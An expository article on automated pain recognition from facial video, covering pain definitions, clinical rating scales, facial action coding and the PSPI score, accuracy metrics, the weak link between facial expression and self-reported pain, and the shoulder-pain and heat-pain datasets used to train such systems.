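# Recognising pain from facial expressions, and using the result in automated decisions

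## What pain is, how it is measured, and what a camera adds

Automated pain recognition is the use of software to estimate how much pain a person is in from recorded signals. Researchers have worked mostly with video of the face. A program finds the face, tracks movements such as a lowered brow or tightly shut eyes, and reports either how intense the pain is or just whether the person is in pain. These programs are built mainly because many patients cannot tell anyone that they hurt. Some nursing homes already use one, a smartphone app called PainChek, and research groups have tried others on hospital patients and people doing physiotherapy.

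When a nurse gives a drug or a machine stops an exercise because of a pain score based on facial expressions, the decision relies on several inferences between the pain and the score, starting from what pain is.

### Pain and nociception

The standard definition of pain comes from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), a professional body of pain researchers and clinicians. Since 2020 it has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with ...". Because pain is an experience, only the person in pain can observe it directly. The word "resembling" allows for pain in people whose doctors can find no injury.

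IASP published six notes with the definition. According to the notes, pain is always personal, and biological, psychological and social factors all influence it. It is different from activity in sensory neurons. People learn the concept of pain through their lives, and others should respect a person's report of it. Pain usually protects the body, but it can also harm a person's functioning and well-being. Speech is only one of several behaviours that express pain, so a person who cannot communicate may still be in pain.

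The note about communication addresses a problem with the 1979 definition, which ended with "or described in terms of such damage". That wording seemed to require speech, and so to exclude newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals. A task force of 14 people spent two years on the revision (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020, *The Revised IASP definition of pain*). Three philosophers, Peter Singer, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea, told the task force that the old definition confused what it is for someone to be in pain with how to tell that someone is. Cameras are relevant only to the second question.

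Cohen, Weisman and Quintner object in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition* that the new wording ties pain to tissue damage but also allows exceptions. They dispute the role of injury, and an alternative definition that Cohen and other colleagues proposed in 2018 also defines pain as an experience.

Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli, such as a burn or a cut. It usually leads to pain, but either can occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of each. A patient under general anaesthesia whose heart rate and blood pressure rise during surgery shows nociception without pain. A patient with central neuropathic pain after a stroke can feel pain without nociception. A heart monitor therefore does not measure pain. Raja and colleagues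 cite an earlier IASP task force which concluded that brain imaging cannot replace what people say about their pain.

### Asking the person

Clinicians start by asking patients how much pain they feel. On a numeric rating scale, the patient picks a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). On a visual analogue scale, the patient marks a point on a line between the same two extremes. Young children who can talk may choose from a row of drawn faces instead. *Beyond the Ladder*, a bedside toolkit for acute pain, keeps self-report as the reference standard for every patient who can communicate.

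Rowbotham, Wardy and colleagues (2014), in *Increased Pain Intensity Is Associated with Greater Verbal Communication Difficulty*, had 26 psychology students each turn a dial that pressed a probe onto a fingernail until the pain reached 3 out of 10 and, in a separate trial, 7 out of 10. The pressure ranged from 0.40 to 0.50 bar for a rating of 3 and from 0.40 to 0.75 bar for a rating of 7. Because these ranges overlap, the researchers could not always have told from the pressure alone which rating a student was aiming for.

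Self-report has its own errors. When a back-pain patient's rating drops from 8 to 4 after treatment, nobody can be sure the pain has halved, a problem Prkachin and Hammal (2021) raise in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*. People also use the scale differently. In one of Prkachin and Hammal's own studies, volunteers who had marked the pain of very cold water as "worst pain imaginable" on the line often then chose words that implied considerably milder pain. Men routinely report less pain than women, which could reflect a difference in sensitivity or in what men think they ought to admit.

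### Watching the person

Some patients cannot report their own pain. *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning* lists newborns, people with advanced dementia, patients under sedation or on a ventilator, and people recovering from neurological events that affect communication. It reports that 50% to 80% of older people with dementia have pain, and that this group gets significantly less pain relief than people of the same age without cognitive impairment. Newborns in intensive care undergo an average of 10 to 14 painful procedures a day. Some people with dementia who cannot use a scale from 0 to 10 can still report their pain by choosing between a few simple words.

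For the rest, staff use an observational pain scale, a checklist on which another person scores pain from what they can see and hear. The Abbey Pain Scale is a common one for dementia. Abbey and colleagues published it in 2004, and the first stage of their study, according to an *Annotated Bibliography* of pain instruments, covered 770 episodes of pain in 52 nursing-home residents. The observer scores six items from 0 (absent) to 3 (severe):

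- vocalisation, such as whimpering, groaning or crying
- facial expression, such as frowning, grimacing or looking frightened
- change in body language, such as fidgeting, rocking or guarding part of the body
- behavioural change, such as new confusion or refusing to eat
- physiological change, such as sweating, or a pulse or temperature outside normal limits
- physical changes, such as skin tears, pressure areas, arthritis or old injuries

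The total score ranges from 0 to 18. NHS Scotland's *The Abbey Pain Scale chart* (2025) classes 0 to 2 as no pain, 3 to 7 as mild, 8 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as severe. The face contributes at most 3 points. The last item hardly measures behaviour, and severe arthritis can add 3 points on it, which is enough to put a resident who shows no sign of discomfort in the "mild" band.

The chart carries a warning that the scale does not separate pain from distress. A resident who groans and rocks out of fear can score as high as one with a broken hip. NHS Scotland therefore treats re-scoring as essential. Staff should watch the resident during movement, such as when showering or turning them, and score again an hour after any treatment. A drop in the score after a painkiller is some evidence that pain was the cause.

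Intensive-care units have their own tool, the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT). Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, used it on patients without breathing tubes, rating facial expression, body movements, muscle tension and vocalisation from 0 to 2 each. All these checklists share the weakness that "no single behavior is specific to pain" (*Generative AI as a bounded elicitation and evidence-synthesis layer for pain assessment*). Herr, Anderson and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pain Assessment in the Patient Unable to Self-Report* that no valid and reliable objective measure of pain exists, and that nurses have to infer pain from what evidence they can gather.

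### Describing a face in numbers

The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, describes facial expressions much more precisely than a phrase like "moderate grimacing". It breaks any expression into action units (AUs), numbered movements that each correspond to a muscle or a small group of muscles. Coders grade the strength of most units from A, a trace, to E, the maximum, and analysts convert the letters to the numbers 1 to 5, with 0 for no movement.

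Prkachin and Hammal cite a systematic review of 37 studies in which a small set of units reliably told faces in pain from faces at rest, whether or not the person had a cognitive impairment. These are the ones that matter most for pain software:

| Part of the face | Action units | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Brow | AU4 | Lowers the brows |
| Cheek and eyelid | AU6, AU7 | Raises the cheeks, tightens the eyelids |
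| Nose and upper lip | AU9, AU10 | Wrinkles the nose, raises the upper lip |
| Eyes | AU43 | Closes the eyes |

In the review, opening the mouth (AU25, AU26 or AU27) also distinguished pain from no pain. Eye closure did so consistently only for clinical pain, not experimentally induced pain. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity score (PSPI), which many models learn to predict, combines the movements in the table into one number from 0 to 16.

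An action unit describes a facial movement but not its meaning. AU4 and AU7 are usually included in descriptions of anger and fear as well as pain, and AU9 appears in disgust too. FACS also takes about 100 hours to learn, and coders need roughly 100 minutes for each minute of recording because they go through the video in slow motion and frame by frame. That is too slow for a ward, and Prkachin and Hammal say the time required is why the large scientific literature on facial expressions of pain has had so little effect on practice.

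### What a camera adds

Software removes most of that labour, so it can check patients far more often than staff do. Cui and colleagues cite a finding that 43.3% of intensive-care units assess sedation and pain relief less often than every four hours. A camera needs no contact with the patient and can run through the night. It also applies the same rule to every face, where two nurses might differ, and it can time the start and fade of a facial movement more precisely than a person can.

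A camera records facial movement, not pain itself. A nurse at the bedside can see the same movement and usually has more evidence, because the nurse also hears groans, notices a guarded arm and knows how the patient looked yesterday. A program can also be consistently wrong, because if it misreads a particular face, it will keep misreading it throughout the night.

### From felt pain to an action

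Rowbotham and colleagues describe the communication of pain in three stages: the experience, the message that the person gives off, and the inference that somebody else draws. Hadjistavropoulos, Craig and colleagues, in *A Biopsychosocial Formulation of Pain Communication*, treat errors as mismatches between those stages. With software in the middle, the chain is longer:

felt pain → facial movement → video → label → model score → threshold → action

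A woman with advanced dementia may have a hip that hurts when a carer turns her in bed. Her face may tighten, or it may hardly move. Even if it tightens, a camera may miss it because her head is in the pillow.

Developers attach a label to each training video, which shows someone other than the patient being assessed, and treat that label as the right answer. It may be a FACS coder's score or the rating that the person in the video gave. If the coders mistook fear for pain, the model learns to do the same. The model then gives the patient a score, which may be wrong because her face is unlike the faces it was trained on. Somebody also chooses a threshold, the score above which the system treats her as being in pain. If it is too high, the system will miss her pain, and if it is too low, it will flag many people who are not in pain. Even a correct flag does not help her if nobody comes, or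 if the nurse gives her a sedative because she seems agitated.

Each step can fail while all the others work, and a good result at one says little about the next.

### Measuring how well a system does

Prkachin and Hammal describe an early detector that learned from videos of people with shoulder pain. It flagged 82% of the video frames that carried a pain label and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. Suppose that a system with the same rates meets 100 people, of whom 50 are in pain:

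| | In pain | Not in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 35 |

Sensitivity is the share of people in pain whom the system flags, here 41 out of 50, or 82%. Specificity is the share of people not in pain whom it does not flag, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. Neither figure gives the chance that a particular flag is correct, because that also depends on how common pain is. In the table, 41 of 56 flags are correct. If only 10 of the 100 people were in pain, the same system would produce about 8 correct flags and 27 false ones.

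Lowering the score threshold for reporting pain detects more people in pain but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person in pain above a randomly chosen person who is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three people in pain score 7, 5 and 3, and two people without pain score 4 and 1, there are six ways to pair a person in pain with a person without. The person in pain scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC can be high even when the threshold in use is badly chosen.

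Researchers often report a correlation for systems that return a pain intensity. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. When two observers rated the pain in 210 of the shoulder videos, their ratings had a correlation of 0.80. Correlation doesn't measure whether the numbers match, so a model that always returned half the patient's own rating would have a perfect correlation of 1 despite understating the pain.

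All of these figures compare a score with a label, and the label may have missed the pain. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people in pain keep a still face, and that the label counts only people whose faces move as being in pain. A model that detects 90% of the people whose faces move and none of the others would have a published sensitivity of 90%, but it would have found only 63 of the 100 people in pain.

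## How closely facial expression follows felt pain

To find out how well a face shows pain, researchers need people who can also say how much pain they feel. In the usual experiment, they heat a small patch of a healthy volunteer's leg or arm, film the face, ask for a pain rating and later score the video with FACS. They can make the same comparison in patients who can talk, when a therapist moves a sore joint.

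### The movements that recur

The systematic review of 37 studies that Prkachin and Hammal cite is *Facial muscle movements encoding pain* (Kunz, Meixner and Lautenbacher, 2019). Narrowed eyes (AU6 and AU7, which pain researchers usually count as one movement) were the most frequent of the pain-related movements it identified. Each of the others appeared more often than movements unrelated to pain, but was still too rare to identify a face in pain on its own.

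People seldom make all of these movements at once. Kunz and Lautenbacher (2014), in *The faces of pain*, sorted the facial expressions of two groups of pain-free volunteers (128 and 112 people) during painful heat. They found four recurring combinations of movements, and many people whose faces did not move at all.

Kunz, Prkachin and colleagues (2021), in *Faces of clinical pain*, repeated the exercise with 126 people who had shoulder pain. A physiotherapist moved the sore arm in four directions, each time until it reached its limit or the patient said stop, and went through the same movements again after a 20-minute break. These are the patterns they found:

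| Pattern | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed eyes only | 39% | 42% |
| Narrowed eyes, open mouth | 25% | 13% |
| Narrowed eyes, wrinkled nose | 18% | 24% |
| Narrowed eyes, lowered brows, closed eyes | 9% | 10% |
| No movement | 9% | 11% |

Before sorting the faces, the researchers rescaled each person's movements against that person's own average. Without this step, the groups would only have separated expressive people from inexpressive ones. But it also means that a faint twitch in one patient counts as much as a full grimace in another, so the table shows the shape of the expressions but not how easy they were to see.

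Between the two rounds, 39% of the patients switched facial pattern. Age, sex, years of pain, medication, disability and pain rating did not predict which pattern a patient would show. The patients with still faces gave pain ratings similar to everyone else's, but that group had only 12 to 14 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### How strongly expression and rating go together

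The broadest measurement of the link is *Self-reports of pain intensity and direct observations of pain behavior* (Labus, Keefe and Jensen, 2003), which pooled 85 results from 29 studies comparing people's own pain ratings with what observers saw. The studies covered pain behaviour in general, including limping, guarding and groaning as well as grimacing, so the result does not describe the face alone.

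Labus and colleagues report an average of z = 0.26. Statisticians use z, a transformed correlation, because it averages better across studies. The formula r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1) turns it back into an ordinary correlation, here 0.25. Squaring that gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, about 6%. The link was stronger under some conditions:

| Condition | z | r | Variance shared |
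|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.26 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Chronic low back pain | 0.30 | 0.29 | 8% |
| Acute pain | 0.35 | 0.34 | 11% |
| One overall score for all behaviours | 0.37 | 0.35 | 13% |
| Rating taken soon after the observation | 0.40 | 0.38 | 14% |

With a correlation of 0.25, if two patients are picked at random, the one who shows more pain behaviour also gives the higher pain rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.38, the highest in the table, it is 62%. Both percentages assume that pain behaviour and pain ratings follow a bell curve.

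Three other factors made no significant difference: how much training the observers had, how relevant the painful task was, and which measure of behaviour the researchers chose. If more training does not bring behaviour and ratings closer together, the gap may lie between the patient's pain and behaviour. In that case, more accurate software would not close it either.

Laboratory studies of the face alone find a link of similar size. *On the relationship between self-report and facial expression of pain* (Kunz, Mylius and colleagues, 2004) found a small but significant correlation. The largest later study, *Sex differences in facial expressions of pain* (Schneider, Lautenbacher and Kunz, 2024), pooled data from 392 healthy adults in seven heat experiments at the same research group. People who rated the pain higher showed more facial expression, but the association was weak in men and weak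 to moderate in women.

Part of that weakness comes from the design. Schneider and colleagues' volunteers each received heat about 3°C above their own pain threshold, so that everyone would feel roughly the same pain. Average ratings in the seven studies ran only from 7.0 to 8.2 out of 10. When ratings hardly differ, no facial measure can correlate strongly with them, so experiments like these probably understate how well facial expressions distinguish mild from severe pain.

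Faces seem least useful for recognising mild pain. In *Discordant Relationship Between Evaluation of Facial Expression and Subjective Pain Rating*, observers' judgements of the face followed the volunteers' own pain ratings only when those were at least 30 out of 100. Below 30, observers judged that most volunteers had no pain. The shoulder patients' average rating was 2.8 out of 10, just under that threshold, so many people who see a physiotherapist may have pain in the range that observers overlook.

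*Discordance between self-report and behavioral pain measures in children*, by Beyer, McGrath and Berde, reports a more discouraging result from 25 children aged three to seven, followed for 36 hours after major operations. The children rated their pain on two different scales, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely, but neither corresponded well to scores on a behavioural checklist. The agreement between the scales suggests that even children this young could use them, though a child who misunderstands one scale may misunderstand the other in the same way.

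### Pain that does not reach the face

About 10% of the shoulder patients showed nothing on their faces in either round, though none reported being free of pain throughout. In the group's heat experiments, 15% to 23% of people had still faces. All these people had several chances to react, and a single episode of pain is even less likely to produce a visible reaction. In *The influence of communicative relations on facial responses to pain*, Karmann, Lautenbacher and colleagues (2014) applied painful heat for five seconds at a time to people sitting alone. Per 100 pulses, they recorded narrowed eyes 44.5 times, lowered brows 29 times and a wrinkled nose or raised lip 24 times. The volunteers rated these pulses at about 82 on a scale where 50 meant "faintly painful".

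Facial expressions of pain come and go even when the pain is prolonged. In *Brain mechanisms associated with facial encoding of affective states*, Kunz, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied pulsing heat to the legs of 23 volunteers in a brain scanner for four two-minute periods. The volunteers rated the pain at 78 out of 100 and its unpleasantness at 84. Their faces showed pain for 142 of the 480 seconds, or about 30% of the time. The expressions came in bursts, on average 26 per person, and a typical burst lasted about five seconds. The researchers had excluded people whose faces stayed still in a trial session, so the share of time spent showing pain would be lower in an ordinary group.

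In the scans, activity during the bursts rose in areas that control movement and areas that process pain, and fell in parts of the prefrontal cortex, which helps to hold back actions. Kunz and colleagues take this to mean that the prefrontal cortex controls whether pain shows on the face. However, the volunteers rated their pain only once per two-minute stretch, so the bursts could also have come when the pain itself grew sharper.

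An experiment with alcohol fits the idea of a gate. In *Alcohol-Induced Disinhibition of Facial Responses to Pain*, Lautenbacher, Horn-Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested 41 healthy adults three times, after a cocktail containing no alcohol, enough to reach 0.6 per mille on the breath, or enough to reach 0.8. Neither the volunteers nor the person testing them knew which drink was which. The researchers expected alcohol to reduce both pain and facial expression. Pain ratings did not change, but the volunteers' faces moved more after the strongest drink. Lowered brows rose from 21 to 30 per 100 painful pulses and raised upper lips from 21 to 32, while on the placebo day brow movement barely changed and lip movement became rarer. The volunteers also got worse at a test of looking away from a circle that appeared on a screen, and those who lost the most control tended to show the largest increase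 in expression.

Age and temperament seem to affect the same control over expression. Oosterman, Traxler and Kunz (2016), in *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses*, tested how well older adults could suppress an automatic response. Those who did this poorly showed more pain on their faces than those with average control, though they rated the pain similarly. Those who did it very well showed little pain, and their faces hardly changed as the stimulus grew stronger. The researchers warn, speculatively, that observers could underestimate pain in this last group. *Freeze-like responses to pain in humans and its modulation by social context* reports that highly anxious volunteers held back their expression of pain when the social setting looked threatening, even though it contained only inanimate faces. A patient who does not trust the nurse might also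 hold back.

Chronic pain may reduce the expression to fewer facial movements. Four-fifths of the shoulder patients had been injured more than six months earlier, and their most common pattern was narrowed eyes alone. Pain-free volunteers exposed to heat did not include a group with this pattern. Other work by the same researchers links narrowed eyes to the intensity of pain, and lowered brows and a wrinkled nose to its unpleasantness. They suggest that people who live with pain for years keep showing how strong it is but stop showing how much it bothers them. Nobody has yet followed patients over time to check this.

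Illness and drugs can also prevent the face from showing pain. A stroke or a palsy can paralyse half the face, and Parkinson's disease can stiffen all of it. Sedatives blunt every reaction. The muscle relaxants that intensive-care staff sometimes give to ventilated patients stop all facial movement without removing the capacity to feel pain, so the face of such a patient gives no information about pain.

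The systematic review showed that people with dementia still express pain in their faces, but dementia may change how strong the expression is. If dementia weakens control over automatic responses, the findings in older adults imply that the same level of pain would produce a stronger expression. A cut-off that suits healthy volunteers would then overstate the pain of some residents.

### Company

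Karmann and colleagues tested whether facial expressions of pain depend on who is watching. They gave each member of 63 couples the same heat in three sessions, once alone, once with an experimenter in the room and once with their partner. People made the same kinds of facial movement in each session, but the amount of movement changed. With the partner there, narrowed eyes rose from 44.5 to 55 per 100 painful pulses and lowered brows from 29 to 35. Pain ratings barely changed, at 82 alone and 81 in each of the other two sessions.

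Women showed less pain on their faces in front of the experimenter than when alone, while men's expressions did not change consistently. The researchers think people show pain to those who are likely to help and hide it from strangers, whose reaction they cannot predict. In all three sessions the volunteers knew a camera was running. Karmann and colleagues suspect this reduced their expressions even in the "alone" session, and a monitoring camera at a patient's bedside could have the same effect.

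People can also change their expression on purpose. In 1991, Craig, Hyde and Patrick compared genuine, suppressed and faked expressions in people with chronic low back pain. Some developers have since tried to build software that detects faking, and a patient it wrongly identifies as faking could be denied treatment.

### Women and men

Earlier studies disagreed about whether women show more pain than men. Of the four that Schneider and colleagues could find in adults without cognitive impairment, two found no difference, one found that women showed more, and one found that they showed less. Most were small, so the researchers combined their own seven samples, which totalled 200 women and 192 men.

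Women had lower pain thresholds, so the researchers gave them slightly less heat, 48.4°C on average against 49.2°C for men. Women's pain ratings were the same as men's, but their facial responses were stronger by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40). Adjusting for the difference in temperature raised the gap to 0.51. A randomly chosen woman would show a stronger facial response than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time before the adjustment and 64% after it. All four kinds of facial movement that the researchers counted were stronger in women.

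The difference between men and women held up fairly well across the seven studies, but its size varied a good deal. In one study the average expression scores were 1.64 for men and 1.72 for women, and in another they were 1.18 and 4.00. One of the seven samples, Karmann and colleagues' couples, had shown no significant sex difference on its own, which illustrates how easily a single study can miss an effect of this size.

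Schneider and colleagues also split the volunteers into thirds by how expressive they were. Among the most expressive women, those who showed more also rated the pain higher (r = 0.25). Among the most expressive men, there was no link (r = 0.02). The researchers conclude that women's faces show how strong the pain is, whereas very expressive men's faces show only that they are in pain. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one-third of the sample, and across all 392 people the link between expression and pain ratings did not differ significantly between the sexes.

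The sample has other limits. The volunteers were healthy, 32 years old on average, and tested at one group's laboratories, mostly by female experimenters. The researchers did not record ethnicity. They suggest that boys learn to hide pain more than girls do, and that severe pain might override this habit and narrow the gap.

If the difference between women and men carries over to patients, a single threshold will identify more women than men at the same level of felt pain, even if the software reads both groups' expressions equally well. Errors that models make on particular groups are an additional problem.

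### The same movements without pain

Anger, fear and disgust involve some of the same facial movements as pain, and happiness also narrows the eyes. Physical effort tightens the face too, which makes pain harder to recognise in rehabilitation. Whether an observer can tell these apart depends on how much of the expression is present. According to *Developmental and Individual Differences in the Neural Processing of Dynamic Expressions*, observers readily separate pain from anger and fear. Pain and anger look alike around the eyes but differ in the cheeks and mouth. An angry person's mouth is closed and the lips are tense.

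That works for a full expression, but in about 40% of the shoulder patients the eyes were the only part of the face that moved consistently. Kunz and colleagues still advise clinicians to look first for narrowed eyes and then for any further sign, and they regard pain as a good hypothesis even when no further sign appears. This is sensible when a therapist is lifting the patient's arm, because the situation already makes pain likely. The inference is much weaker when a camera records a resident with narrowed eyes in a dayroom.

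Training helps people recognise pain in faces to some extent. Kunz and Lautenbacher showed in 2015 that observers were better at telling pain from disgust and from a neutral face after a short course on the different facial patterns of pain.

### In defence of the face

All of these comparisons treat people's pain ratings as accurate, but the ratings contain errors too. Karmann and colleagues cite several experiments in which men reported less pain to a woman than to a man. In their own study, ratings may have stayed level across the three sessions partly because volunteers entered them on a screen that neither the partner nor the experimenter could see. A patient who answers a nurse aloud has no such privacy. People also repeat their ratings less consistently when the pain is mild. Errors in the ratings lower their correlation with facial expression even where the face follows the pain closely,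 so a face that has a correlation of 0.25 with self-report may have a higher correlation with the pain itself.

Facial expressions and pain ratings may also reflect partly different things. In *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024), Picard, Kunz and colleagues scanned volunteers during brief painful heat. They tested four patterns of brain activity from earlier research, developed mostly to predict pain ratings or judgements about pain. None of the four predicted how much a volunteer's face moved, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.07. They then trained a new pattern to predict facial expression. On scans held back from training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.54 with the actual expression scores.

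The new pattern had little in common with the four older ones. It performed better when it used the whole brain than when it used only the movement area, so it reflects more than the command to move the muscles. When the heat hurt but the face stayed still, the pattern responded no more than it did to harmless warmth. The researchers argue that the face adds information about pain that ratings leave out. But much of that information may concern whether people let pain show. The study cannot settle this, because it had few volunteers and did not test the pattern on other unpleasant states such as disgust.

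The strongest evidence that facial expression follows felt pain comes from people who find it harder to describe their pain. *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses* compares adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities and a control group. In both groups, facial scores rose with the strength of the stimulus, and people with higher scores reported more pain. Measures such as heart rate and skin conductance did not rise and fall with the stimulus in either group. People with disabilities had higher facial scores than the controls at every strength, so the scores ranked their pain sensibly, but a scale made for the controls would have overstated it. For someone who cannot answer a question at all, a sign like this may be the best that staff can get.

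### What a perfect reader would still get wrong

Even software that coded every facial movement correctly would miss people who keep a still face when in pain, however long it watched them. If 15% to 23% of people in pain do this, as in the heat experiments, the software would miss about 10 of every 50. At the shoulder patients' rate of about 10%, it would miss five.

Observers also miss pain when they watch only briefly. A photograph taken at a random moment of the two-minute heat would have caught a pained face about three times in ten, even among people known to be expressive. Video of the whole two minutes would have recorded six or seven bursts of pained expression from the average volunteer. Continuous video therefore has an advantage over a nurse who looks in for a few seconds, as long as the score keeps these peaks instead of averaging them away.

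The software would be much worse at estimating how strong the pain is. The shoulder patients' ratings had a standard deviation of 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so guessing the average for every patient would typically give an error of about 2.2. Predicting the rating from the face, with the highest correlation in Labus and colleagues' table (0.38), would reduce the typical error to 2.0. A patient with a predicted rating of 3 could easily give a rating of 1 or 5. Some of that error comes from the ratings themselves, but nobody knows how much.

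The perfect reader's false alarm rate is harder to estimate, because the heat experiments compare pain with harmless warmth in calm volunteers sitting still and looking at a screen. Hospital wards also have patients who are frightened, nauseous or angry, and the experiments did not measure how often their expressions would be mistaken for pain.

Comparing a person's scores from different times, as nursing-home staff do when they score a resident again after a painkiller, avoids part of the problem because lasting differences in expressiveness between people don't affect the comparison. But the circumstances have to be alike each time. If the resident's husband was in the room for only one of the assessments, her face may have changed because of him.

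## What the systems are trained to predict

Developers train pain software on four kinds of label: a score computed from the face, the strength of a painful stimulus, the person's own rating, and an observer's rating. Papers tend to call all four "pain", although they can differ for the same person at the same moment.

### A score computed from the face

Most models learn to predict PSPI. The psychologist Kenneth Prkachin found in 1992 that four facial actions carried most of the information about pain. He and Patricia Solomon confirmed this with 129 people who had shoulder pain, in *The structure, reliability and validity of pain expression* (2008). Their score adds the four actions together:

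PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

Here "max" means the larger of the two numbers. Closed eyes (AU43) add at most 1 point, so the maximum total is 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16. For example, a face with lowered brows at 3, raised cheeks at 2, tightened eyelids at 4, a wrinkled nose at 1, a raised upper lip at 2, and closed eyes scores 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 10. The cheeks and nose add nothing because the eyelids and lip scored higher.

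The formula has no term for an open mouth, which the review of 37 studies also linked to pain. *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025) also lists raised eyebrows and head and body movements among the omissions, and recommends that researchers stop treating PSPI as the right answer. Closed eyes add a point whether the person is wincing, blinking or asleep.

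A more basic problem is that PSPI is circular as a label for software that reads faces. It is calculated only from six facial action units, so a model that predicts it perfectly has learned to code faces as a FACS coder would, not to measure pain. If a patient hurts but keeps a still face, her label is 0, and training pushes the model towards 0 for similar faces. *Automated Assessment of Pain* calls for datasets with an independent standard for deciding whether someone is in pain. PSPI cannot be that standard for these models, because it is derived from the same face the model takes as input.

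The evidence that PSPI reflects pain therefore has to come from comparing it with another measure, such as the person's own rating. *ReMiX-MAE* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the correlation between the two in Prkachin and Solomon's study as 0.36 to 0.37. *Pain in 3D* (2025) describes PSPI as strongly correlated with self-report, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. At 0.36, even a model that predicted PSPI perfectly would share only about 13% of its variance with people's ratings. A model whose output had a correlation of 0.8 with PSPI would reach about 0.29 with the ratings (0.8 × 0.36), provided its errors were unrelated to pain. Perfecting that model would raise its correlation with the ratings by only 0.07.

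Bi and colleagues did not find even this modest link in their own clinic. They used a phone to film 36 people with chronic pain before and after pain-relief injections, and asked them to rate their pain from 0 to 10 straight after each recording. Across 72 videos of about a minute each, the correlation between average PSPI and the rating was −0.07. Some patients got high PSPI scores while reporting little pain, often because they were talking, which lowers the brows and tightens the eyelids. Others reported severe pain but showed hardly any expression. Software coded the facial movements, using blinks in place of closed eyes, so coding errors may explain part of the result. The patients also did no painful task during filming, so they had few sudden pains to react to.

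Researchers keep using PSPI partly because it gives them a label for every frame of video. This greatly increases the number of labels in the archive they train on most often.

### The shoulder-pain videos

The UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, named after the University of Northern British Columbia and McMaster University, accounted for about 41% of the work on automatic pain assessment from faces, according to a 2019 review cited by Prkachin and Hammal. *Painful Data*, by Lucey, Cohn and colleagues, describes how the archive came from a study by Prkachin and Solomon. The study's 129 participants were recruited from three physiotherapy clinics and through advertisements on the McMaster campus, and more than half were taking medication for their pain. Each of them raised and rotated the sore arm and the other arm in standard tests. In the active tests they stood and moved the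 arm as far as they could. In the passive tests they lay on a bed while a physiotherapist moved it.

The public archive contains only active tests, with 200 clips from 25 people. Kunz and colleagues sorted the facial patterns of 126 patients from the passive tests. The camera initially faced the patient in the active tests, whereas in the passive tests it filmed the face from below and well to the side.

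After each test the patients rated the worst pain it had caused on a visual analogue scale. They then chose one of 15 phrases for how intense the pain was, from "extremely weak" to "extremely intense", and one of 15 for how unpleasant it was, from "bearable" to "excruciating". Trained observers later watched the videos and rated the pain from 0 to 5. FACS coders graded 11 action units in each of the 48,398 frames. They agreed 95% of the time on a sample of 1,738 frames coded twice.

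Most of those frames show no expression of pain:

| PSPI | Frames | Share of all frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,029 | 82.7% |
| 1–2 | 5,260 | 10.9% |
| 3–6 | 2,726 | 5.6% |
| 7–14 | 378 | 0.8% |
| 15–16 | 5 | 0.01% |

*Pain in 3D* attributes the shortage of strong expressions to ethical limits on causing severe pain in order to film it. A model trained on the archive therefore has very few examples of these expressions, which matter most on a ward. The archive also includes few people, and Prkachin and Hammal cite earlier work in which software for detecting action units kept improving until the training set had about 60 people.

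Many developers reduce PSPI scores to "pain" or "no pain", but they use different thresholds. *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (Green, Shang and colleagues, 2025) counts any score above 0 as pain, which gives 8,369 pain frames. *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics* (Dai, Broekens and Truong, 2019) counts only scores of 3 or more, which gives 3,109, and drops the 5,260 frames that score above 0 but below 3.

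Dai and colleagues also found that a model trained on such a split can learn to separate moving faces from still ones instead of recognising pain. Their "no pain" frames were mostly still faces, and when they tried the trained model on themselves, it classed every frame with facial movement as pain. Training on the archive alone did not require the model to learn any finer distinction.

### The strength of a stimulus

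In a laboratory, researchers can use the stimulus they gave the volunteer as the label. *The BioVid Heat Pain Database* describes the best-known example, which the University of Magdeburg recorded with the University of Ulm. The researchers applied heat to the arms of 90 healthy volunteers. They first measured each person's pain threshold, where heat begins to hurt, and pain tolerance, the most heat the person would accept, and used these to set four temperatures. Each volunteer received every temperature 20 times in random order, with the peak held for four seconds and a pause of 8 to 12 seconds between stimuli.

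Part A of the database, which most face studies use, covers 87 people. Each person has 20 clips at each of five levels (no heat and the four temperatures), for a total of 8,700 clips of 5.5 seconds. The five classes are the same size, unlike those in the shoulder archive. *Head movements and postures as pain behavior* (Werner, Al-Hamadi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the experimenter left the room during the main part of the experiment to reduce social influences on how people behaved.

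The temperatures differ from person to person, and the top level is the most heat each volunteer would accept. The label therefore contains some self-report, but the volunteer gave it only once, beforehand, so the label cannot reflect whether the twentieth exposure hurt more or less than the first.

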